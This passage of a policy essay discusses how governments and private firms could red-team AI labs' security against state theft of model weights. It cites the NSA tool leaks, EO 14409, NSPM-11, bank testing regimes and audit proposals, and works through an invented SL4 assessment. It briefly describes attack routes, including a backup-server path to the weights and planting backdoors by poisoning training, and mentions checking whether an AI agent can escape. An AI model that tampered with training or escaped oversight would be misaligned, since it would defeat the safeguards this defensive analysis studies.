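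People with clearances can check some of this work on the public's behalf. By law, ODNI sends Congress's intelligence committees a classified report each year on the equities process. Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* says the classified report must cover flaws excluded from review as well as those submitted, so the committees can see much more than the 39 disclosures the public knows about. But members of Congress are rarely hackers, and they can't publish what they read.

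An agency could also publish a summary that leaves out its methods. For example, it could say that testers with an ordinary employee's laptop reached the dummy weights in six weeks, and that the lab has since closed that route. This would help an attacker very little, and readers would learn far more from it than from "the lab meets SL4". The summary should also list the attacks that the testers were not allowed to try.

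Neither remedy fully solves the problem of checking an agency's finding that a lab is secure. If the agency says that the lab's shielding would defeat a secret listening method, even a cleared reviewer may have to ask the agency's own experts whether this is true.

### Agencies lose secrets too

A red-team report lists ways to steal from the lab, and spies could also get the report from any agency that keeps a copy. American intelligence agencies have failed to protect secrets they valued highly.

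In August 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools taken from the NSA. The following April it released EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that the agency had kept for years. Microsoft had issued a fix in March, but many organisations hadn't installed it. In May, within a month of the release, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked victims' files and demanded payment, to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack.

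In March 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing documents about the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. A jury later convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of stealing them. An internal CIA review found that staff had shared administrator passwords and that the agency lacked effective controls on removable drives. The agency could estimate only that the thief had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The reviewers added that if the files had gone to a foreign state and not been published, the CIA might still not have known about the theft.

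Thieves can also learn from what stolen records leave out. Ladish recounts in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that the CIA kept its personnel records out of the database that Chinese hackers stole from the US personnel office. The Chinese could identify CIA officers posing as diplomats because they were missing from a database that included real diplomats. The United States had to withdraw officers from several countries.

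These cases are good evidence that an agency can lose a lab's report, but not that the lab or a private company would keep it safer. The Russian hackers behind the SolarWinds operation also stole red-team tools from FireEye, a private security company. The risk also rises with the number of organisations that hold a copy. If the lab and two other organisations each had an independent 3 per cent chance of losing the report in a year, the chance that at least one would lose it would be about 9 per cent. The lab can reduce the danger by letting officials read the full report only on its premises, and by fixing the worst weaknesses before anyone writes a version to take away.

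### Too few people

CISA spent eight months on SILENTSHIELD, which suggests how long a serious test takes. At that pace, one team could test three labs in two years, and it would have no time for the government networks it exists to protect.

The agencies have also been shrinking. CISA had more than 3,000 employees at the start of 2025. By June 2026 it had lost a third of its workforce and faced a proposed $500 million budget cut, according to Federal News Network's *The AI arms race everyone's ignoring* (2026). The article is a commentary from Xint, a company that finds software flaws, and argues for more government action on them. In early 2025 CISA also ended some red-team contracts, and one contractor said more than 100 people had lost their jobs. CISA replied that its red team was still operating.

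The NSA set out to cut about 2,000 civilian jobs in 2025 and had reportedly done so by late that year. President Trump dismissed its director, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025, and an acting director ran the agency for the rest of the year. CAISI's first director left in February 2025, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. CAISI is much smaller than the other two, and there are few reliable public figures for the size of its staff.

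None of these totals shows how many skilled attackers left. People with good outside offers are the most likely to resign, and AI labs have advertised security jobs with base pay above $300,000. Most federal salaries were capped at $195,200 in 2025, although some cybersecurity jobs pay more.

Operators who stay in government may know little about AI infrastructure. A skilled operator might take over a lab's Windows network but not recognise the system that stores partly trained models. The lab's engineers can explain it, but they will naturally draw attention to the parts they already worry about. Pairing government operators with private testers who have worked on AI clusters would avoid depending on the lab for this knowledge.

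Government operators could spend a week reviewing a private team's attack plan and pointing out what a foreign intelligence service would do differently, instead of running a long test.

### Law and borders

The NSA's authority to protect networks mainly covers systems that handle classified or military information, and a private lab's network normally handles neither. A 1981 executive order also limits what intelligence agencies may collect about "US persons", a term that includes most companies incorporated in the United States.

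Government testing of a lab's network is much less difficult if the lab consents. There is precedent for this, since the NSA already offers free automated penetration tests to companies with Pentagon contracts. But a lab that the Pentagon had barred from its contracts might not qualify.

The lab can't consent to a government test on behalf of everyone it affects. Employees have private messages on their phones and sometimes on their work computers, and testers may come across evidence of debts, affairs or relatives abroad. The Fourth Amendment to the US constitution, which restricts searches, binds the government and people working for it, but not a company acting on its own. Employees, particularly those on visas, may also have more to fear if an official finds something incriminating than if a private tester does. The lab and the agency should agree beforehand what testers must ignore,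 what they must delete, and whether they may pass anything to the police or immigration officials.

Government testers are also harder to use at sites outside their own country. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and in 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a large data centre in Abu Dhabi. An NSA team could hardly test either site without the host government's agreement. The host might also watch the test and learn the team's methods. In Europe, privacy law limits what a lab can tell a foreign agency about its staff. A private company can work abroad more easily, though it must still obey local hacking laws.

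### Which objections apply to private assessors

Most of these problems don't disappear when a lab hires a private company, although they take different forms.

| Objection | How it applies to a private company |
|---|---|
| It may keep flaws quiet | Some security companies sell exploits, so the contract should require them to report every flaw |
| It may use findings against the lab | It has no power to ban products, but it may also work for the lab's rivals |
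| Outsiders can't check the result | The lab can use a non-disclosure agreement to suppress a bad report |
| It may leak | A company that tests several labs holds a list of weaknesses for each |
| It has too few people | It competes for the same former state operators |
| The law limits what it can do | It needs consent for every system and has no official immunity |

Private assessors also have a conflict of interest that a government team usually doesn't, because the lab pays them and can hire someone else next time. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work. It approved Enron accounts that hid large debts. Companies that test AI labs often sell them other services or want early access to their models.

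The strength of the conflict of interest depends on what the lab is buying. A lab that wants a certificate will prefer an assessor who is likely to grant one. A red team builds its reputation by breaking in, so it has some reason to try hard even when the client would like it to fail. But the client can still restrict what the team may do or ask it to soften its report.

Better evidence comes from pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally choose and pay their own auditors. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran a two-year experiment in which some factories got randomly assigned auditors instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. They were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard. The same arrangement could make private assessments of AI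 labs more honest, but a second team's failure to break in would confirm the first team's result less firmly than a second pollution reading confirms the first.

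## Arranging an independent assessment

For an independent assessment, someone has to decide which attacker a lab must withstand, attack the lab, pay for the work, read the findings, and make the lab fix the problems. One organisation could do all of this, but most arrangements divide the work between a government, private companies and the lab itself. The American government began a large testing programme for AI labs in 2026, but it tests their models, not their defences.

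### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the NSA, CISA and the Treasury must develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* describes this access as 30 days before release, but trusted partners may get a model well before the public does.

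A lab that refuses to give access still can't refuse the label. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the NSA may assess a model without telling its developer the result.

The order doesn't specify what kind of attacker labs must withstand. Its opening section includes a promise to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but no later section arranges or requires a test of a lab's network, staff or buildings. The provision on access mentions cybersecurity and insider risk, but only to protect a model while officials are using it. The order creates no licensing requirement, so agencies can't use it to make a lab fix any weaknesses.

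The White House finalised the testing framework on 3 August without disclosing the document, the metrics or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The document was still unpublished in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework as a test of what models can do, which matches the order. The NSA's deputy director said in late August that the agency wanted access to all the models, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

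The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch its mistakes. It proposes adding federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres have secure buildings and experience working with the agencies, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. The proposal concerns models, but the same centres could help assess a lab's defences. But they would not be fully independent of the government, because many rely on Pentagon contracts.

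### CAISI's agreements with five labs

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has voluntary agreements with five companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. CPO Magazine names Google, Microsoft and xAI as the other three. CAISI says it has completed more than 40 evaluations of models before their release.

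These evaluations also concern models. CAISI's researchers have found flaws in a lab's product, ChatGPT Agent, but the agreements do not cover attempts to break into the labs themselves. Officials do not block releases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, so a company could ignore the findings.

The public may also learn less from these tests than it used to. *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) asks about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings.

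CAISI changed its name in the autumn to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 16 October, it joined the NSA and CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in AI training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices include preventing unauthorized copying of model weights, but the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that they deal with incidents in which an AI agent is the source, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident the computer system is the target. They recommend independent outside auditors, who could help a lab with both kinds of incident, but checking whether an AI agent can escape doesn't show whether a foreign spy can get in.

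### The memorandum that covers labs' defences

A memorandum that Trump signed three days after the executive order contains the closest thing to a government programme for testing labs' own security. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that the memorandum is meant to speed up military and intelligence use of AI and to guard the most advanced models from foreign adversaries.

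The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the NSA, the Department of War, the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, helping to vet staff, improving the security of data centres and holding "joint AI red-team exercises". The memorandum doesn't define these exercises, which could mean attacking a lab's network or trying to make a model misbehave. Its definition of "AI security" covers chips, servers and networks as well as models, so the agencies could lawfully choose either reading.

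The 120 days ended in early October. As of the start of December, the agencies do not appear to have announced any such exercise, though they might keep one secret.

The same memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies. Agencies may make exceptions for up to a year, including for testing and sharing threat intelligence. A lab in a dispute with the Pentagon could therefore still receive government help, but only as long as officials renewed the exception.

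Government agencies can also warn labs about an attacker without testing the labs' security. In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI reported that Chinese AI companies were systematically copying American models' abilities by distillation, or training a new model on another model's answers (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). This warning helps labs choose which attacker to assess their security against, but a company can distil a model through ordinary access, so stopping distillation requires different defences from those that protect the weights.

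CISA may have a smaller part in future work. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found no visible role for it in the task force the White House set up in the autumn. This weakens the option of using testers from a government agency that defends networks and doesn't spy.

### What Congress has asked of the NSA

Congress has told the NSA to advise AI labs on security but has not told it to test them. Section 6601 of the 2026 defence act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), became law in December 2025 and requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by hostile states. The agency must identify weaknesses in advanced AI and the parts of the supply chain that would help an adversary most. It may consult willing private companies.

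The section sets no deadline, and the NSA can publish the guidance in classified form, which engineers without clearances could not read.

According to Congress.wiki (2025), an earlier House bill would have had the NSA study leading developers' weak spots and consider when security needs might be high enough to warrant heavy government involvement. It also called for a hypothetical plan for highly secure, government-run AI systems. Section 6601 kept the idea of guidance but left out that plan.

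Section 1513 of the same act may have more effect on some labs. It requires the Pentagon to write security standards for the AI it buys, and Lawfare, a legal website, explains that these standards will become conditions of the relevant contracts. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* shows that the standards must address insiders, tampering and theft. The Pentagon could then refuse to buy from a lab that left a weakness unrepaired, but it would have no such power over a lab that didn't sell to it.

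By early November, the House had passed its version of the next year's defence act, but the Senate had not begun debating its own. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House bill would renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies legal protection when they exchange information with the government about attacks. The law was due to expire on 11 December. If it lapsed, a lab's lawyers might advise the lab to tell the government less about intruders.

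### How banking regulators supervise private testers

Governments already oversee test attacks on banks without carrying them out. The Bank of England started its programme, CBEST, in 2014. The European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks followed with TIBER-EU in 2018, and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required similar tests at selected financial institutions since January 2025.

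A CBEST test has four phases. First, the bank and its regulator agree on which services to test. A threat-intelligence company then studies who would attack them and how, and a penetration-testing company carries out attacks based on that research. Finally, the bank plans its repairs and the regulator follows up on them. The bank pays both companies but must choose them from an accredited list. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, can contribute what it knows about the threat.

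Under the EU's rules, a test has three phases: preparation, testing (which includes the threat research) and closure. The testers must attack live systems for at least 12 weeks, and only a small group inside the bank may know about the test. If the testers get stuck, that group can give them a "leg-up", such as a working login, so that they don't spend the whole test trying to get in. Afterwards the testers and the defenders go through the attack together.

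DORA normally requires a test at least every three years, though a supervisor can change the interval. The detailed rules that the European Commission adopted in 2025 require outside testers to provide at least five references from earlier work. The team's manager needs five years' experience in penetration testing and red-teaming, and at least two other members need two years each. The rules don't require anyone to have worked for a government.

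The supervisor has to approve the scope of the test, so the bank can't quietly leave out its weakest systems, which is one of the most common ways to get a reassuring result. The supervisor also sees a summary of the findings and the repair plan, then issues a document confirming that the test followed the rules. Supervisors in other EU countries can rely on that document without repeating the test.

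The public sees much less. British regulators publish the weaknesses that recur across CBEST tests but don't name the banks, so readers can't tell whether a particular bank is secure. The regulators have repeatedly reported poor passwords, badly configured systems and staff who fall for deception, all of which also turned up in the American government exercises.

These tests do not reach OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The smallest team the EU rules allow is three people working for 12 weeks, or about 0.7 person-years. An OC5 operation with 1,000 people over two years takes 2,000 person-years, nearly 2,900 times the test team's effort. Even a standard state operation (OC4) takes more than 140 times that team's effort. Leg-ups make up for part of the difference, but a threat-intelligence company can describe only the state methods that someone has detected or disclosed.

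The method would still suit AI labs well. An authority with access to intelligence approves the threat to be simulated and the scope of the test, and testers who can work for any lab carry out the attack. To copy it, the United States would need a supervisor with authority over labs, and neither the NSA nor CAISI has that authority.

### Splitting the attack between two teams

Banerjee and Aarne would give government operators a larger role. They propose that the Department of Homeland Security, the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies periodically run two-part exercises at government expense. An intelligence team would try to reach the training data, computing clusters and development systems, while private specialists would try to corrupt a model using access provided by the lab. Banerjee and Aarne suggest Gray Swan AI, Palisade Research and Trail of Bits for the private role.

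Dividing the work by skill can give a misleading result, because a real attacker would have to do both jobs in turn. Suppose the intelligence team has a 30 per cent chance of getting in, and the specialists, starting with full control of the training system, have a 50 per cent chance of planting a backdoor. Multiplying these invented figures gives an estimated risk of 15 per cent. But if the intelligence team usually gets only an ordinary engineer's account, and the specialists succeed 10 per cent of the time from there, the risk is 3 per cent. The specialists should therefore run at least one round with exactly the access the intelligence team obtained.

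Poisoned text on public websites doesn't fit this plan. Banerjee and Aarne are unsure how to test for it, because later training may remove the planted behaviour, and a test that succeeded too well could force a lab to restart an expensive training run.

The exercises would start with one or two volunteer labs and add two or three more in the second year. By the third year, they could become compulsory for developers that hold large federal contracts or that the government designates as critical infrastructure. Starting slowly would give officials time to learn how labs work and limit the harm if the first exercises went badly. But the labs most confident in their security are the most likely to volunteer, so their good results would be weak evidence about the security of other labs.

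### Private audits

An auditor can examine far more of a company than a red team can attack. Brundage and colleagues propose regular private audits of AI developers, covering information security, deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. The auditors would see confidential records, interview staff, and check whether the company's claims are true and its practices meet recognised standards.

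The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves and how far the auditor had to rely on the company's own claims. AAL-1 matches the best current practice and mostly concerns particular systems. AAL-2, which Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach soon, gives auditors more confidential information and covers the company as a whole. They think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

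An assurance level is therefore different from a security level. An auditor might establish at AAL-2 that a lab has all the controls for SL3, or find at AAL-4 that a completely honest lab has poor security. Even an audit at the highest assurance level would not show that a lab could withstand an OC5 operation, because a lab can be truthful about its defences without knowing how a state would get past them.

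Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial links to labs and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Boards and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report, and the public would get a summary. These rules would make an auditor harder to influence, but somebody would still have to give the auditor or a regulator the power to order repairs.

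### Audit laws and the White House accord

Laws on AI audits cover security in much less detail than this proposal does. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights, but not to hire an auditor. AB 1405, a California bill proposed that year, would have the state register AI auditors and limit their conflicts of interest, but would not itself require an audit.

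California's SB 813, in its 2025 form, would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. A certified developer would get some legal protection in lawsuits over harm from its model. The private bodies would write the detailed standards, so how well a developer had to guard against foreign spies would depend on which body it chose, and it might choose the least demanding one.

Illinois's SB 315 relies on independent audits of the largest developers. An auditor who checks a lab only against the lab's own framework may never consider attacks by foreign governments. None of these state measures requires testers to attack a lab as a foreign intelligence service would.

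The EU's Code of Practice comes closer, listing independent security reviews and red-teaming of networks and buildings among the ways companies can check their defences, but its more detailed rules on outside evaluators concern tests of models. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to protect them adequately against cyberattacks. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could therefore put real pressure on a lab to fix weaknesses, though it would have to decide what "adequate" means.

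On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls. According to the Associated Press, it calls for an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Nobody can enforce it in court. The auditor might test whether a lab follows its own rules on access to model weights, or might only check that the rules exist. Anyone who relies on the accord as evidence of security should ask which attackers the auditor considered and whether anyone tried to break in.

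*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a stricter system, with dedicated examiners inside the labs and penalties for companies that hide risks. Federal agencies would set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards required at each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Theft of model weights is not one of those hazards, so security against spies would be covered only if agencies included it in the required safeguards.

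### RAND's four governance models

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a 2025 RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues, compares four ways to enforce or encourage better security. It draws on case studies of seven American systems for enforcing security standards, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and on interviews with experts from government and industry.

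Mitch and colleagues' most demanding model is a new law that sets compulsory standards for high-risk developers. A new institute in the Commerce Department would inspect labs, and government testers would try to break into them. The institute could fine a lab or suspend its operations. Mitch and colleagues rate the resulting security as high, and this is their only compulsory model meant to protect labs against nation-states. They also expect it to cost the industry the most.

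A second model uses federal purchasing. Labs that wanted government customers would have to meet a standard and hire an outside assessor, and the government could withdraw its approval if they stopped complying. This would cost less, but a lab could avoid the requirements by giving up those customers. A third model would let an industry consortium certify its members, again with outside audits. Mitch and colleagues think such a consortium would probably set weaker standards to attract members, although labs might take the rules more seriously if they had helped write them.

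The last model is voluntary cooperation, which includes sharing intelligence and giving more labs access to government penetration tests and staff vetting. NSPM-11 is close to this model. Mitch and colleagues rate the security that voluntary cooperation would achieve as low, because it would help only in particular areas and only at labs that chose to take part. But it requires no new law, so the government could start at once.

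These ratings are expert judgements, not measurements. They also compare whole systems of rules, so a voluntary test by skilled attackers could reveal more about one lab than a compulsory inspection by unskilled inspectors.

| Arrangement | Who sets the threat | Who attacks | Who pays | Who sees the findings | Who can compel repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership under NSPM-11 | Left to the partners | Left to the partners | Left to the partners | Left to the partners | Nobody |
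| EU bank testing | Private researchers, with the supervisor's approval | Private testers | The bank | The bank and its supervisor | The supervisor |
| Banerjee and Aarne's exercises | The government | Intelligence team and private specialists | The government | Participants; other labs get anonymised lessons | Nobody at first |
| Audits proposed by Brundage and colleagues | Standards and the lab's own claims | Nobody, unless the audit includes a red team | Usually the lab | The board, some regulators, and the public in summary | Nobody without a further law |
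| RAND's compulsory model | The government | Government testers | Labs bear heavy compliance costs | The regulator; it publishes failures to comply | The regulator |

The compulsory model would need an act of Congress. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January 2027 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on the safety of advanced models, and notes some Republican support (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). But Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and the firm thinks the scope and timing of any law are uncertain. For now, an American lab that wants a thorough assessment has to arrange one itself.

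### Dividing the work for a lab that claims SL4

Suppose an American lab claims that the weights of its newest model are secured to SL4, RAND's level for withstanding most standard state operations. The lab hires a private assessor, and the NSA agrees to help through a partnership under NSPM-11. The events and figures in this example are invented.

| Step | Team | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
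| Choose the attacker | Joint | The NSA describes current state methods; an outside panel with security clearances chooses which attacker the lab must withstand |
| Review the controls | Private | Finds every copy of the weights and checks who can reach it |
| Look for intruders already inside | Joint | A private company searches, using signs of state groups that the NSA supplies |
| Attack the network | Private, then joint | Private testers begin; NSA operators join when they stop finding ways in |
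| Approach staff and enter buildings | Private | Former state operators test people and sites within the law |
| Check for leaked signals | Joint | A private laboratory measures them; the NSA judges whether a foreign service could use them |
| Interpret the results | Private | The assessor writes the report and records the NSA's advice separately |
| Decide how much risk is acceptable | Neither | A public body decides or, if none exists, the lab's board does so on the record |
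| Check the repairs | Private | The testers repeat every successful attack |

The claim covers only the weights, so the plan leaves out attempts to corrupt training. If the lab also claimed that nobody could tamper with its models, private machine-learning specialists would need to attack a replica of its training system.

Six private testers spend five months on the network, which costs $1 million at $400,000 a year each. In the third month, starting from an ordinary employee's laptop, they copy the dummy weight file through a backup server. This is enough to reject the claim that the lab is at SL4 before the NSA's operators are needed.

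The lab removes the backup server's access to the weights. The testers repeat the attack, fail, and find no other route in the remaining two months. Three NSA operators then spend two weeks reading the testers' plans and logs and four weeks working beside them, for a total of 18 person-weeks of government time. A six-person government team running an eight-month exercise, the length of SILENTSHIELD, would need about 208 person-weeks.

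The operators notice that nobody has tried getting in through the company that maintains the data centre's cooling equipment. The company refuses to let anyone attack its network, so the lab gives the testers a cooling engineer's login and badge. They reach the cooling system's controls but not the model weights. The test shows what an intruder could do with that access, but not how easily a state could break into the cooling company.

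Suppose the private team alone would have broken into 40 per cent of vulnerable labs, and the operators' help raised this to 70 per cent. An assessor who began 50 per cent confident in the lab would be 77 per cent confident after the final attack failed, compared with 62.5 per cent without the operators. The full state-level team in the earlier example raised confidence further, to 91 per cent, but this assessment took less than a tenth of the government time. The assessor would still need evidence from the design, such as measured limits on how fast data can leave, before accepting the claim.

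The lab pays a fixed fee into a fund that the outside panel controls, so the lab can't withhold money because it dislikes the result. The NSA pays its own staff. The full report stays on the lab's premises, where the board, the panel and cleared officials can read it. The contract gives the lab 90 days to fix each serious weakness. After that, the panel can announce that it no longer supports the lab's claim, which is the strongest penalty available without a new law.

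The panel also publishes a short statement reporting that testers reached the dummy weights once, that the lab closed the route, and that a second attempt with help from state operators failed. The statement also lists what nobody tried, including blackmail, intercepting communications and attacking the cooling company's own network. It expires after a year, or earlier if the lab opens a new data centre or moves the weights.

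If the NSA declined to help, the private assessor could still do most of this work and hire former operators to review the attack plan. But she would have no current intelligence for choosing which attacker to imitate, and no good way to judge whether the shielding was strong enough. She could report that the lab withstood a private team imitating a state, but she should list those two points as unchecked and not confirm SL4.
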